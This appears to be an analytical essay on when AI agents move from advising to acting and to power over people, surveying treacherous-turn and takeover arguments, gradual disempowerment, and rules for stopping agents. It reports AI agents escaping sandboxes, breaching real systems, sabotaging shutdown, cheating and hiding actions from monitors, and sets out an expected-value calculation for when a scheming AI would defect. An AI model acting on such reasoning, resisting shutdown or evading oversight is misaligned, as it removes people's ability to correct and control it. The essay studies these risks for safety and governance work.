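Waiting can also make the step bigger. A company that gives agents a little more access each year sees small failures early, while the agents are still too weak to do much damage. A company that gives no access until 2026 and then connects everything moves in a single day from getting advice to letting agents work unsupervised for hours. This is a reason to start early with low stakes, much as Karnofsky wanted people to learn from a tool's mistakes. But it doesn't justify connecting agents to everything now, because a company that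 comes to depend on an agent may find it hard to take access away.

Access can also be granted by degrees. The shop could first let the model read orders, then prepare refunds for approval, then make refunds of up to £40, and later make larger ones. If the shop spreads this over six months, the consequences will change fairly gradually. Each new permission is still a distinct step, because it takes effect at once and without any change to the model. The shop decides how many steps there are and how much each one allows the model to do.

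Authority can change as abruptly as access. Ferreira separates a person's mandate, which entitles an agent to act on their behalf, from the owner's power to keep the agent running or shut it down. A customer who withdraws the mandate immediately ends the agent's right to book flights for them, though the agent may keep running and be just as capable. Unless someone also removes its access to the customer's card, it can still make purchases it no longer has the right to make.

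Across the whole economy, thousands of these steps produce a smooth curve. Each of the large companies that were scaling up agents in McKinsey's survey may have switched them on in an afternoon, but they didn't all do it on the same day. The curve would be less smooth if many of them relied on one supplier that enabled a new function for all its customers overnight.

### When test agents reached real systems

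Developers usually test risky abilities in closed environments, where an agent's commands affect only computers set aside for the purpose. A command that does no harm there may break the law if it reaches someone else's computer, even if the agent chose it in the same way.

In 2026, agents under test crossed that line several times. In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part. Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

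Anthropic's case fits the argument about access closely. The models were doing what the tests required, and a mistake in the setup gave their actions real targets. OpenAI's case fits less well, because the company had not meant the agents to have the access they used. If an agent can obtain access that nobody gave it, access depends partly on ability, and people can't limit the size of the step just by choosing which functions to connect. Gradual gains in ability might then produce a sudden change in consequences without anyone deciding to allow it.

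Such behaviour is more a matter of how often a model does it than of whether it does. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. If every run had the same independent chance of going wrong, ten runs would have a 57% chance of including at least one such action, and 50 runs a 99% chance. The compounding that makes long tasks difficult for agents also makes rare misbehaviour likely across many runs. Even if the rate fell to one run in 1,000, a company that ran an agent 10,000 times a day would still have about ten such runs every day.

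A gradual change is safer than a sudden one mainly because people have time to notice it and respond, but they can do that only if the early signs are visible. The Decoder reports that METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating reassuring in one way, since it suggested that more serious problems would also come to light. METR added that it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI reviewed and approved METR's post before publication. A fall in observed misbehaviour could therefore mean either that the danger is shrinking or that it has become harder to see.

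### Can a vague line still be useful?

Some cases will remain hard to classify as acting or only advising. A booking agent might fill in the payment page and leave the customer to press the last button. It might instead buy the ticket unless the customer objects within ten minutes, or buy one that the airline will refund for 24 hours.

The distinction between answering and acting can be useful even if the passage from one to the other is gradual. Noon and midnight are different even though nobody can name the second at which day becomes night. Listing fares is clearly giving advice, and buying a non-refundable ticket with nobody supervising is clearly acting, however people decide to treat the cases in between.

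Even if the line between answering and acting is vague, a system can cross it suddenly. A dimmer and an ordinary switch can both take a room from dark to light, and the word "dark" is equally vague in both cases, but only the dimmer passes through the half-lit stages. An airline that goes overnight from listing fares to charging cards makes an abrupt change, as the ordinary switch does.

The thresholds for execution, goals and independence may also be crossed at different speeds. A system can cross the execution threshold in an afternoon because a person only has to connect it to other systems. It is more likely to cross the goal threshold gradually, since an agent may at first recover from one blocked route in ten, and a later version from five in ten. Independence could also come slowly or in part, as Roden allowed. Connecting an agent to a bank account can therefore make its mistakes much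 more expensive without changing how persistently it pursues a goal or how much it depends on people to keep it running.

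## When would the ability to act become the power to prevail over people?

An agent with access to someone's bank account can lose them a lot of money, but they can still close the account. The bank may reverse some payments, and the developer can fix the fault before the next version. Much of the writing on catastrophic risk places the decisive point far beyond a system's first action, because remedies like these work only while people can stop the system. If a system could prevail against everyone who tried to stop it, nobody could correct a mistake in its goals.

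### The treacherous turn

Bostrom gave the best-known reason why people might not see this point coming. In a passage of *Superintelligence* reproduced in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he describes a scenario in which driverless vehicles crash less often as their software improves, and military robots cause fewer unintended casualties. People conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. Researchers then build a general AI and test it in isolation, where its behaviour also improves as it becomes more intelligent. They then release it, which leads to disaster.

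Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn. A weak AI with aims of its own does best by cooperating, because people would shut it down if it didn't. The Alignment Forum's *Treacherous Turn* adds that a weak agent may also gain from trading with others, while a strong one can take what it wants by force. The researchers in the story read their data correctly, but the trend held only for systems too weak to prevail over people.

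A hypothetical calculation shows how an AI could suddenly turn against people. Suppose it values getting its own way at 100, continuing to cooperate at 30, and being deleted after a failed attempt at 0. If an attempt would succeed with probability p, its expected value is 100p, so the AI does better to cooperate until p passes 30%, and it is just as helpful at 29% as at 1%. Vinge imagined an awakening, but this turn requires only that the AI become slightly stronger.

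The AI also wouldn't need to wait until it was certain to win. If it expected its developers to replace it next month, cooperation might be worth only 5, and it would try as soon as its chance of winning passed 5%. Most such attempts would fail, and people would learn from them. Bostrom's AI gives no warning only if it can safely wait. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were far too weak to defeat the people who investigated them, so they don't look like systems that were waiting until they could win, though other systems might wait.

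The argument depends on demanding assumptions about the AI. The AI must want something that lasts beyond its current task, since an agent that cares only about booking today's flight has no reason to wait. It must understand that people could stop it now and might be unable to later. It must also behave well in every test that could expose it, even if researchers inspect its internal workings. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists a related precondition, that some AI systems will know what they are and whether they are in training or in use.

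One of Bostrom's own variants needs much less. An AI aims to make its project's sponsor happy, and at first it can do this only by being helpful, pleasant and profitable. Later it becomes intelligent enough to realise that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would serve the same goal better. The AI has no secret plan during its early tests, so a search for deception at that stage would find nothing. It would need to hide its idea only if it had the idea before it was strong enough to carry it out.

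In another variant, an AI might malfunction in a deliberately reassuring way, so that engineers think they have learned something and put more trust in a successor with similar goals. This variant requires more of the AI, which would have to predict how engineers will interpret its failure and care about its goal more than its own survival.

Concealment also limits what testing can show. Suppose researchers think a new AI is 60% likely to be safe, 30% likely to be openly unsafe, and 10% likely to be unsafe but able to hide it. An openly unsafe AI fails each test half the time, and the other two kinds always pass. After ten passes, the AI is almost certainly not openly unsafe, and the probability that it is safe has risen to about 86%. But the probability that it is unsafe and hiding it has also risen, from 10% to about 14%, and another thousand passes would hardly change either figure. To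 distinguish these two possibilities, the researchers need a test on which a pretender would behave differently from a safe AI, such as a convincing but fake opportunity to escape.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the case for catastrophe into steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). His argument is about what he calls APS ("advanced, planning, strategically aware") systems. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans to pursue objectives, using a model of the world. That model is good enough to predict what would follow from gaining or keeping power. For example, the system could work out, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off.

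Each probability below is Carlsmith's original estimate for the period up to 2070, assuming that the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Building APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
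| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great harm, such as more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these estimates gives about 5%. According to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% a year later. A product of this many estimates is sensitive to small changes in them. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five more than doubles the result, to 12%.

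The table also separates harmful action from victory. The first four estimates multiply to 13.5%, and including the fifth reduces this to 5.4%. Carlsmith therefore thought AI systems were considerably more likely to do a trillion dollars' worth of damage in pursuit of power than to end up permanently in charge, because people would stop them in most of the cases where they did such damage.

Agency matters most in the first three premises. If developers can get everything they want from systems that don't plan, or from bounded services like Drexler's, they have little incentive to build APS systems. The third premise relies on the idea that power helps with so many goals that a capable planner with a flawed goal will probably seek it. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow separates the claim that power is useful for most goals from the claim that a superintelligent agent would pursue it. One of his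 counterexamples is an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Amassing resources would only slow it down. For goals chosen at random, Gallow does find a bias towards options that leave more choices open later, but this is much weaker than a drive for money or weapons.

However, developers don't choose goals at random. A company may want an agent to increase the company's market share for ten years, and money and influence would help the agent throughout. Gallow's result is therefore more reassuring about goals like the one in the milk example than about goals like this one.

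An agent may never consider seeking power, even when power would help. Carlsmith distinguishes "clean" agents, which reason from a goal to whatever means would achieve it, from "messy" ones, which act on a mix of habits and impulses. A messy agent could be superhuman at running a warehouse and still never consider bribing the safety inspector. Carlsmith says that confusion about abstractions like agency is one of the most likely ways his argument could mislead.

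### Before and after

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide the development of AI into the time before a system could defeat humanity and the time after. Engineers can experiment in the first period, but their methods have to work in the second, when a failure would leave nobody to try again. One of their comparisons is to space probes, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach after launch.

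They doubt that lessons from earlier systems will carry over, because a system able to defeat humanity would be more intelligent than any that engineers had studied and would have options those systems lacked. In Bostrom's example, an AI can at first please its sponsor only by being helpful. However long people observed it at that stage, they would not learn what it will do once it can act directly on his brain.

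Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for the magazine Asterisk, and the philosopher Will MacAskill both objected that the argument relies on an assumption of sudden progress. If each generation of AI is only a little stronger than the last, engineers can study systems that are almost able to prevail over people and use them to help check their successors. Yudkowsky and Soares maintain that their case doesn't require a jump, because however smoothly AI improves, some system will be the first that could prevail, and the safeguards have to work on that one the first time.

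Their reply is correct, but it follows from the definition of the dividing line and doesn't show that the first dangerous system would differ much from the one before it. If a system with a 35% chance of defeating humanity cooperates because it shares people's aims, a similar one with a 40% chance will probably cooperate too. If the first cooperates only because its chances are too low, the extra five points could be enough to lead the second to stop cooperating. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether AI systems have goals that they would act on only if they expected to succeed, and partly on how much changes between one version and the next. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will grow eightfold between major versions released a year apart.

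### Which abilities would be enough?

The usual terms for marking AI progress, such as "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence", don't specify the abilities a system would need to overpower people. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a post on LessWrong, proposes a different milestone, "strategically superhuman AI agents", which would be better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. The abilities it lists for such agents are predicting how people and groups will behave, social skills such as persuasion and coalition building, and making plans that last for years and adapt when circumstances change. People with these abilities tend to be leading chief executives, military officers and statesmen.

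On this view, an AI could become dangerous without being good at everything. An AI that couldn't turn a Rubik's Cube, for example, could pay or persuade someone to do it. The post predicts that AI agents will pose no existential risk until they match humans at strategy, but will pose one soon afterwards. People would then need either to give such agents compatible goals or to understand and limit their abilities with increasing accuracy. The post counts humanity as having lost on the day someone builds a strategically superhuman agent without either safeguard, even if nothing terrible happens that day.

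A commenter objected that a small agent on a laptop, with little money and neither safeguard, would hardly defeat humanity. The commenter had Claude summarize the author's reply. According to that summary, such an agent counts as strategically superhuman only if it has enough resources to compete with the best human strategists. An AI sealed inside a perfect simulation would have no strategic power at all. This condition is the most useful part of the proposal because it makes the milestone depend on affordances as well as intelligence.

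The milestone also becomes harder to reach as people improve. If generals and executives have good AI advisers, an agent has to outperform the advised humans. Another commenter suggested that people might stay ahead in this way indefinitely. The author thought this possible in principle but doubted it would work, because an AI agent could use most of the same aids.

Even an agent better than any human group might not prevail over all human groups combined. A chess grandmaster can beat anyone in a small town, but not if the grandmaster starts with only a king and two pawns against a full set of pieces. The post makes a stronger case for which skills to watch than for when those skills would be enough to win.

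### Brock's objection to the gorilla

Writers on superintelligence often compare people with animals without specifying which skills matter. Bostrom told NPR in 2015 that humans owe their power over other animals to intelligence, so machines that exceeded human intelligence could be very powerful relative to people. His example was the gorilla, whose fate depends on what humans do. Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, objects that listeners get a picture of helplessness without learning which of a machine's capacities would put them in the gorilla's position. He argues that anyone who makes the comparison should identify what the machine can do and explain how this becomes power over people who may oppose it.

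Brock thinks the word "smarter" hides several claims, each of which needs evidence. One is that a system that is better at a task is "generally smarter", and another is that a generally smarter system can pursue a future of its own choosing. He also points out that researchers define intelligence differently. François Chollet defines it by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, while Bostrom means roughly the ability to find means to an end. A system might do very well on familiar tasks and still learn unfamiliar ones slowly, and meeting either definition would not show that it has interests of its own. Brock accepts that agents can do destructive work if people connect them to important systems. But he insists that a goal in the engineering sense is not an experienced desire, and that a machine can resist interruption without fearing death.

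*You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (Smith, 2026) is a recent example of what Brock dislikes. After his pet rabbit bit his finger, the economics writer Noah Smith reflects that a tiger would have killed him, and that people generally keep pets weaker than themselves for good reason. He then applies this principle to intelligence, citing AI's gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But a tiger is dangerous despite being much less intelligent than its owner, and human Olympiad medallists don't have power over everyone else.

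The history of gorillas also supports Brock. People with brains much like ours lived for tens of thousands of years without threatening the gorilla's survival. They became a threat as they accumulated tools, written knowledge and organisations of millions of people. A defender of the comparison could answer that an AI would start with most of that written knowledge, and that its developers could run thousands of copies at once. That is a reasonable argument, but it relies on copying and inherited knowledge, and would work without the comparison to gorillas.

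Brock's objection applies less to Carlsmith and the LessWrong post, since both name the capacities they mean. His question still applies to Carlsmith's fifth premise, where power-seeking systems have to overcome everyone who resists them. Carlsmith's 40% is a judgement about how such a conflict would go, and nobody has observed one. The people resisting would also have AI. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* points out that systems that could help someone design a deadly virus could also help others develop vaccines. Defence may still be slower, since a virus can spread while factories are only starting to make the vaccine.

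### Losing influence without a fight

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose control of their future without any AI trying to take it, whereas everyone discussed so far has imagined a contest between people and AI.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well, though imperfectly. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also need people to function. Kulveit and colleagues think this is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen them run without people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Governments need taxpayers and officials, and even a dictator needs soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd.

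If AI does this work more cheaply, the dependence disappears. Companies replace staff, and states automate their armies and offices, to keep up with rivals. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states funded by oil revenue, which rely less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. In the milder outcome, which they call relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford food or land because AI-run businesses outbid them.

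The obvious remedies can move the problem elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. Nobody goes hungry, but citizens now depend on a government that no longer needs their work or their taxes. If it later cuts the payments, they can't go on strike. Companies that profit from automation can also use some of that profit to lobby against limits on it.

In this account, no single system has to cross the power threshold. Every agent could do exactly what its owner asked, with no hidden goals and no interest in power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) accordingly classes gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many agents involved and no single defining event. People might discover that they had lost control only when they tried to reverse a decision and found that no one had to comply. By then,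 the automated companies and agencies would together be able to prevail over them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises such scenarios for showing society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues, like Atoosa Kasirzadeh in a similar account of accumulating harms, include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the slide, such as people interpreting what is happening to them and organising against it, sometimes in advance. Jedlička therefore expects conflict, reversals and sudden turns, and thinks that just expecting very advanced AI could cause some of the greatest disruption.

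He is right that the scenario needs more politics. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate, and they propose measures such as compulsory human oversight and taxes on AI revenue. But they expect most limits on AI's influence to be stopgaps, because the more a limit costs companies and countries, the more reason they have to get around it. The timing of any resistance therefore matters a great deal. Workers can win concessions by striking while their employers still need them, so they have the most bargaining power early, when the danger seems remote, and may have very little by the time it is obvious.

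### What evidence would favour each view?

To support the idea of a treacherous turn, researchers would have to find systems that behave well in ordinary tests but differently when they have good reason to believe they could succeed. Finding plans to do this in a model's internal workings would be even stronger evidence. The idea would look less likely if the rate of misbehaviour in weaker models reliably predicted the rate in stronger ones, including in tests that offered a believable chance of success. Yudkowsky and Soares could still say that no test offers a real chance of defeating humanity, so such evidence can weaken their claim but can't refute it.

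Answering Brock's question would require contests against people who resist. Researchers could give an agent and several expert teams the same budget in a simulated market or war game, tell the teams what they are facing, and let them use their own AI tools. If the agent kept winning as its opponents adapted, it would have the kind of advantage that Brock says the gorilla comparison never establishes. If it won only until they understood its methods, high scores on individual tasks would be poor evidence of power.

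Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. Wages alone could mislead, because in a simplified model in the paper they rise at first as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. A fall in labour's share of GDP wouldn't show that people had lost influence, because they might keep it through votes and ownership. Norway, for instance, has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth, although its democratic institutions were well established before it found the oil.

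A more direct test is whether people can still take over decisions they have handed to AI. A tax office that relies on AI could have its staff make the decisions for a week at a quiet time of year. If the staff no longer know how to assess a tax return, or the delay is too disruptive to accept, the office has already lost control of that work, even if the software has always worked as instructed.

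## Where do laws and company policies draw the line?

A tax office that wants its staff to keep control has to specify which decisions its software may make alone. Suppose it requires staff approval for refunds above £1,000. A refund of £1,010 is hardly riskier than one of £990, but only the larger one needs approval. Speed limits work the same way. Danger rises gradually with speed, but legislators set a specific limit because drivers need to know in advance whether they are breaking the law.

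A precise limit is also easy to stay just below. Software that needs approval for payments above £1,000 could pay a £5,000 refund in six parts of about £833 without anyone's approval. What a rule measures therefore matters as much as where it sets the limit. Rules and proposals for AI differ in what they measure: how much control people give up, whether people can interrupt a system, which tools it can use, or what the underlying model could do with the right tools.

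### How much control people give up

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at Hugging Face, ranks agents on five levels by how much of a program's behaviour the model determines. The examples in the table apply these levels to the shop with the broken lamps.

| Level | What the model determines | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Summarises a complaint for an employee |
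| Router | Which of several prepared paths the program takes | Sends a complaint to "refunds" or "repairs" |
| Tool call | Which function runs, and with what details | Requests a £40 refund on one order |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions run, in what order, and when to stop | Looks up the order, checks the stock and sends a new lamp |
| Fully autonomous agent | The code itself, which the model writes and runs | Writes and runs its own program to change the shop's accounts |

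At the first four levels, developers decide which functions exist, so they can, for example, block all communication with outsiders. A fully autonomous agent could write the missing function itself. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should develop such agents, which they define as systems that can write and execute their own code "beyond predefined constraints".

To support this, they collected claims about agents from research, industry surveys, marketing and news articles, and sorted the benefits and risks under 14 values. They concluded that more autonomy means more risk for privacy, safety, security and flexibility, but both benefits and risks for other values, such as efficiency. They also describe a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning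 systems and found the mistake.

The false alarm is a good argument for keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons, but it also shows a weakness in the scale, which measures the model's control over the program and leaves out what the program can affect. A router that chooses between "launch" and "wait" is only at the second level, yet it would be far more dangerous than a fully autonomous agent that writes computer games on an isolated machine.

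The proposed ban is also hard to apply to coding agents, which routinely write and run code. In the paper's table of levels, an agent is fully autonomous if it creates and executes new code, but in the text it must also be able to go beyond limits that people have set. The ban would cover a coding agent confined to a virtual computer under the table's definition, but under the text's definition it would do so only if the agent could escape the virtual computer.

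Some supporters of full autonomy object to a ban because they think an artificial general intelligence would have to be fully autonomous and could help to end hunger or limit climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over any such system. Their reply is convincing for work that can wait, such as developing a new crop that a laboratory can check before anyone plants it, but less convincing for a bomb-disposal robot that has lost its radio link. Their paper also analyzes what others have claimed and does not measure how much harm each level of autonomy causes.

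Liu and colleagues place the paper among works that argue for or against a course of action but don't offer a repeatable way to classify systems. Their framework scores systems on autonomy and 11 other dimensions, including how many people a failure could harm and whether anyone could reverse it. A high score on any one dimension puts a system in the highest risk tier, so the missile router would belong there no matter how little control it had over its own program.

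### Whether anyone can stop it

Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, asks who may halt a system that is already running. The article concentrates on agents that a person oversees only occasionally, because they are the hardest to stop. The model's developer, the company that deploys it, the cloud provider and the user each control part of such an agent, and if one of them shuts down its part, the other parts may keep running. An agent might also work against the attempt to stop it, whereas the law on dangerous machinery assumes that only people do that. For example, it was Volkswagen's staff who programmed its diesel cars to cheat in emissions tests.

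The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts them in a safe state. Companies that deploy these systems must suspend their use if they have reason to think the systems pose a risk. According to Perez, the Act does not specify who may order a suspension, what evidence they need or when the system may start again.

A button alone can fail even on a simple machine. In February 2026, a man fell on an escalator at a station near Boston and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone was allowed to use, and he died ten days later. Perez argues that a law on stopping has to settle four matters:

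- what people can physically stop, and at which points
- who has the authority to stop it
- what evidence justifies doing so
- whose knowledge counts in the decision

Authority matters because an agent can be too obedient as well as too resistant. In one case that Perez describes, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. In other tests, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Those tests were artificial, and in a benchmark of more realistic situations, models resisted shutdown about 16% of the time. Even so, revoking the surrounding program's password or cutting its connection is safer than relying on the model's cooperation, because it works whatever the model writes.

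Perez therefore proposes a legal duty to maintain a means of stopping an agent at every point where someone could halt it. In an emergency, public authorities could order a halt at the infrastructure level. They and independent evaluators would also have a right to the evidence they need. Because a stop can fail or come too late, the proposal includes backup channels and plans for containing and repairing the damage.

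To find out how often people stop harmful systems, Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained in the analysis, nobody stopped the system. In cases such as deepfakes and fraud, someone usually had the technical means to intervene but no clear legal authority. In cases involving vehicles, robots and agents, people usually lacked the technical means. Perez also examined 40 laws, policies and other governance documents and found that only seven had binding requirements for stopping systems.

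The database collects cases of harm, so it will tend to miss systems that someone stopped in time. The 80% figure therefore doesn't show how often attempts to stop AI fail. Stops were also more common for more autonomous systems, perhaps because people watch self-driving cars more closely than loan-scoring software.

Rules for stopping an agent work best when its actions take a while. An agent that spends three hours copying files gives people time to revoke its password, but a bank transfer may be complete before anyone reads the alert. Limits on what an agent can do are more useful for fast actions.

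### Which tools it can use

OpenAI imposed a limit of that kind on itself in September 2026, after an agent in training got around the restrictions on its internet access. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, the company stopped that training run and then decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model.

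A pause on tool use draws the line almost exactly at the execution threshold. It removes only the model's means of acting, leaving its knowledge and any goals it may have unchanged. A company can impose or lift the pause within hours, which makes it useful in an emergency.

OpenAI's wording was ambiguous because "with tool-use" could apply to all three activities or only to inference. The Associated Press report *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a pause in training. But Exame's *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026) describes a pause in training with tools, and adds that OpenAI had not clarified whether it covered only tools that give internet access. A calculator and a web browser are both tools, but only the browser would let an agent contact an outside chatbot, as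 this one did, so a law would have to specify which tools it covered.

The company decided to end the pause only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done further red-teaming, which means attacking its own system to find weaknesses. Teams of agents did the red-teaming by trying to break out of their restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training and internal use on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* puts this 11 days after the pause began.

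The news became public on 23 October. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI had barred internet access before it restarted training. The restriction that remained after the pause was therefore much narrower than a halt to all tool use. This makes commercial sense, since a coding agent that can't run code is of little use, but it relies heavily on the barrier between the agent and the internet.

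OpenAI decided for itself when it had met its conditions. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several new vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had since patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

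The September incident also illustrates why Perez asks about more than the button. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's automatic safety switch didn't trigger, and that staff shut down the test by hand two and a half hours after receiving an alert. The Los Angeles Times reports that OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again.

### What a model could do

Many AI companies also have safety policies with capability thresholds, which depend on what a model could do, whether or not anyone has given it access. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. A model could reach such a threshold on an isolated computer without having attacked anyone.

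Acting that early makes sense because a rule that applied only once a model had access could come too late. Someone can connect a model to the internet in an afternoon, thieves could copy it, and an agent may find a way past its restrictions, as OpenAI's did. However, capability is harder to establish than access. An administrator can look up which functions an agent has, whereas METR's estimates of what agents can do have very wide margins of error. Models can also deliberately do badly in tests, which researchers call sandbagging.

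A dispute over two Anthropic models shows how capability and access interact. Perez recounts that in June 2026 the company released one model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards removed, went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems and run infrastructure. The public received Claude Fable 5, which passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Both had the same underlying abilities, but Fable 5 users had access to fewer of them.

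Three days after the public release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The government cited a way to bypass the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities.

Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the method. The model was no less capable than before, so presumably better control over access satisfied the government. In practice, a capability threshold may therefore determine which models need strong safeguards, while the safeguards restrict what people and programs can do with those models.

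Capability thresholds also miss harm that takes little skill. A simple script with a company's bank password can empty the account. The thresholds don't help much once a system is running, either. Perez compared the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft and found that none provides for halting a model that is already running.

### When an agent hires a person

Rules that let software advise but require a person to act rely on that person to check the software. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes how an agent could get around that check by hiring people online. On the website RentAHuman, one agent asked for someone to meet its user, David, at the door of a Barcelona club with a cold Pepsi. Whoever took the job would have done the physical task on the agent's instructions.

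An agent could use the same arrangement to carry out a crime. It might pay one person to rent a van, another to collect a parcel and a third to deliver it, without telling any of them the whole plan. Krook argues that under current law an AI can't "act" or have a guilty mind. The people it hires are probably liable only if they knew enough about the crime, and the agent's user may never have intended one. It is possible that nobody would be responsible.

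The law is stricter with human advisers. In England, someone who encourages a crime with the necessary intent can be as guilty as the person who carries it out. Krook cites a court's example in which a man hears that someone intends to kill his wife, and answering "oh goody" is enough to count as encouragement. In 2021 a chatbot told a man who was planning to assassinate the Queen that his purpose was "very wise". Krook thinks a human who had written the chatbot's messages would probably have been guilty.

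To close the gap, Krook would hold users and hired workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, so a prosecutor wouldn't have to prove intent. Developers would be strictly liable for certain large-scale harms. Strict liability seems fairer to users, who choose to give an agent a credit card, than to a courier who can't know what is in a parcel.

### A payments agent under each rule

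Suppose a wholesaler's agent reads invoices and drafts payments in the company's own accounting software. It can't send them, so a clerk reviews each draft and sends it to the bank. The table shows how the rules would apply to this agent and to the same agent with permission to send payments itself. The table's entries are inferences from the published criteria.

| Rule | May only draft | May also send |
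|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues' levels | Multi-step agent, below the level they would ban | Multi-step agent, below the level they would ban |
| Liu and colleagues' risk tiers | Medium risk, if no other dimension scores high | High risk |
| Perez's concern with interruption | Mostly outside it, since a clerk decides on each payment | Within it, if people check only occasionally |
| Pause on tool use, read broadly | Has to stop | Has to stop |
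| Ban on internet access | Can continue | Probably has to stop, since payments must reach the bank |
| Capability threshold | Depends on the model | Depends on the model, with the same result |

Allowing an agent to send as well as draft doesn't change its level on Mitchell and colleagues' scale, because sending is just one more function on a list that developers control. Yet they warn that an agent connected to a bank account could drain it. Liu and colleagues' framework does separate the two, scoring content creation as medium and full authority to execute transactions as high. But the distinction can be lost when an agent drafts payments directly on the bank's website, because access to another organisation's system already counts as high risk.

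A capability threshold gives the same result in both columns. If the model could break into the bank's computers, the company would need strong safeguards even for drafting. If it couldn't, the threshold wouldn't require those safeguards, even where the model could send £50,000 to a fraudster.

Whether the agent only drafts payments depends on what happens to the drafts. If the accounting software sends every draft at five o'clock unless the clerk objects, payments go out without anyone deciding to send them, and the agent belongs in the right-hand column whatever its permissions are called. The same is largely true if the clerk has 48 seconds for each payment and approves them all. An agent that can send email could also ask a colleague in another office to make an urgent transfer, much as Krook's agents hire strangers.

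The wholesaler could therefore define "sending" by its effect, so that the rule covers any arrangement in which money leaves the account without a person's considered approval. Bank transfers are hard to reverse, which is one of Rashid's criteria for an act, so it makes sense to require that approval before the money moves. The company could also give the agent a login that the bank won't accept for payments, and name someone who can cancel it at any hour.
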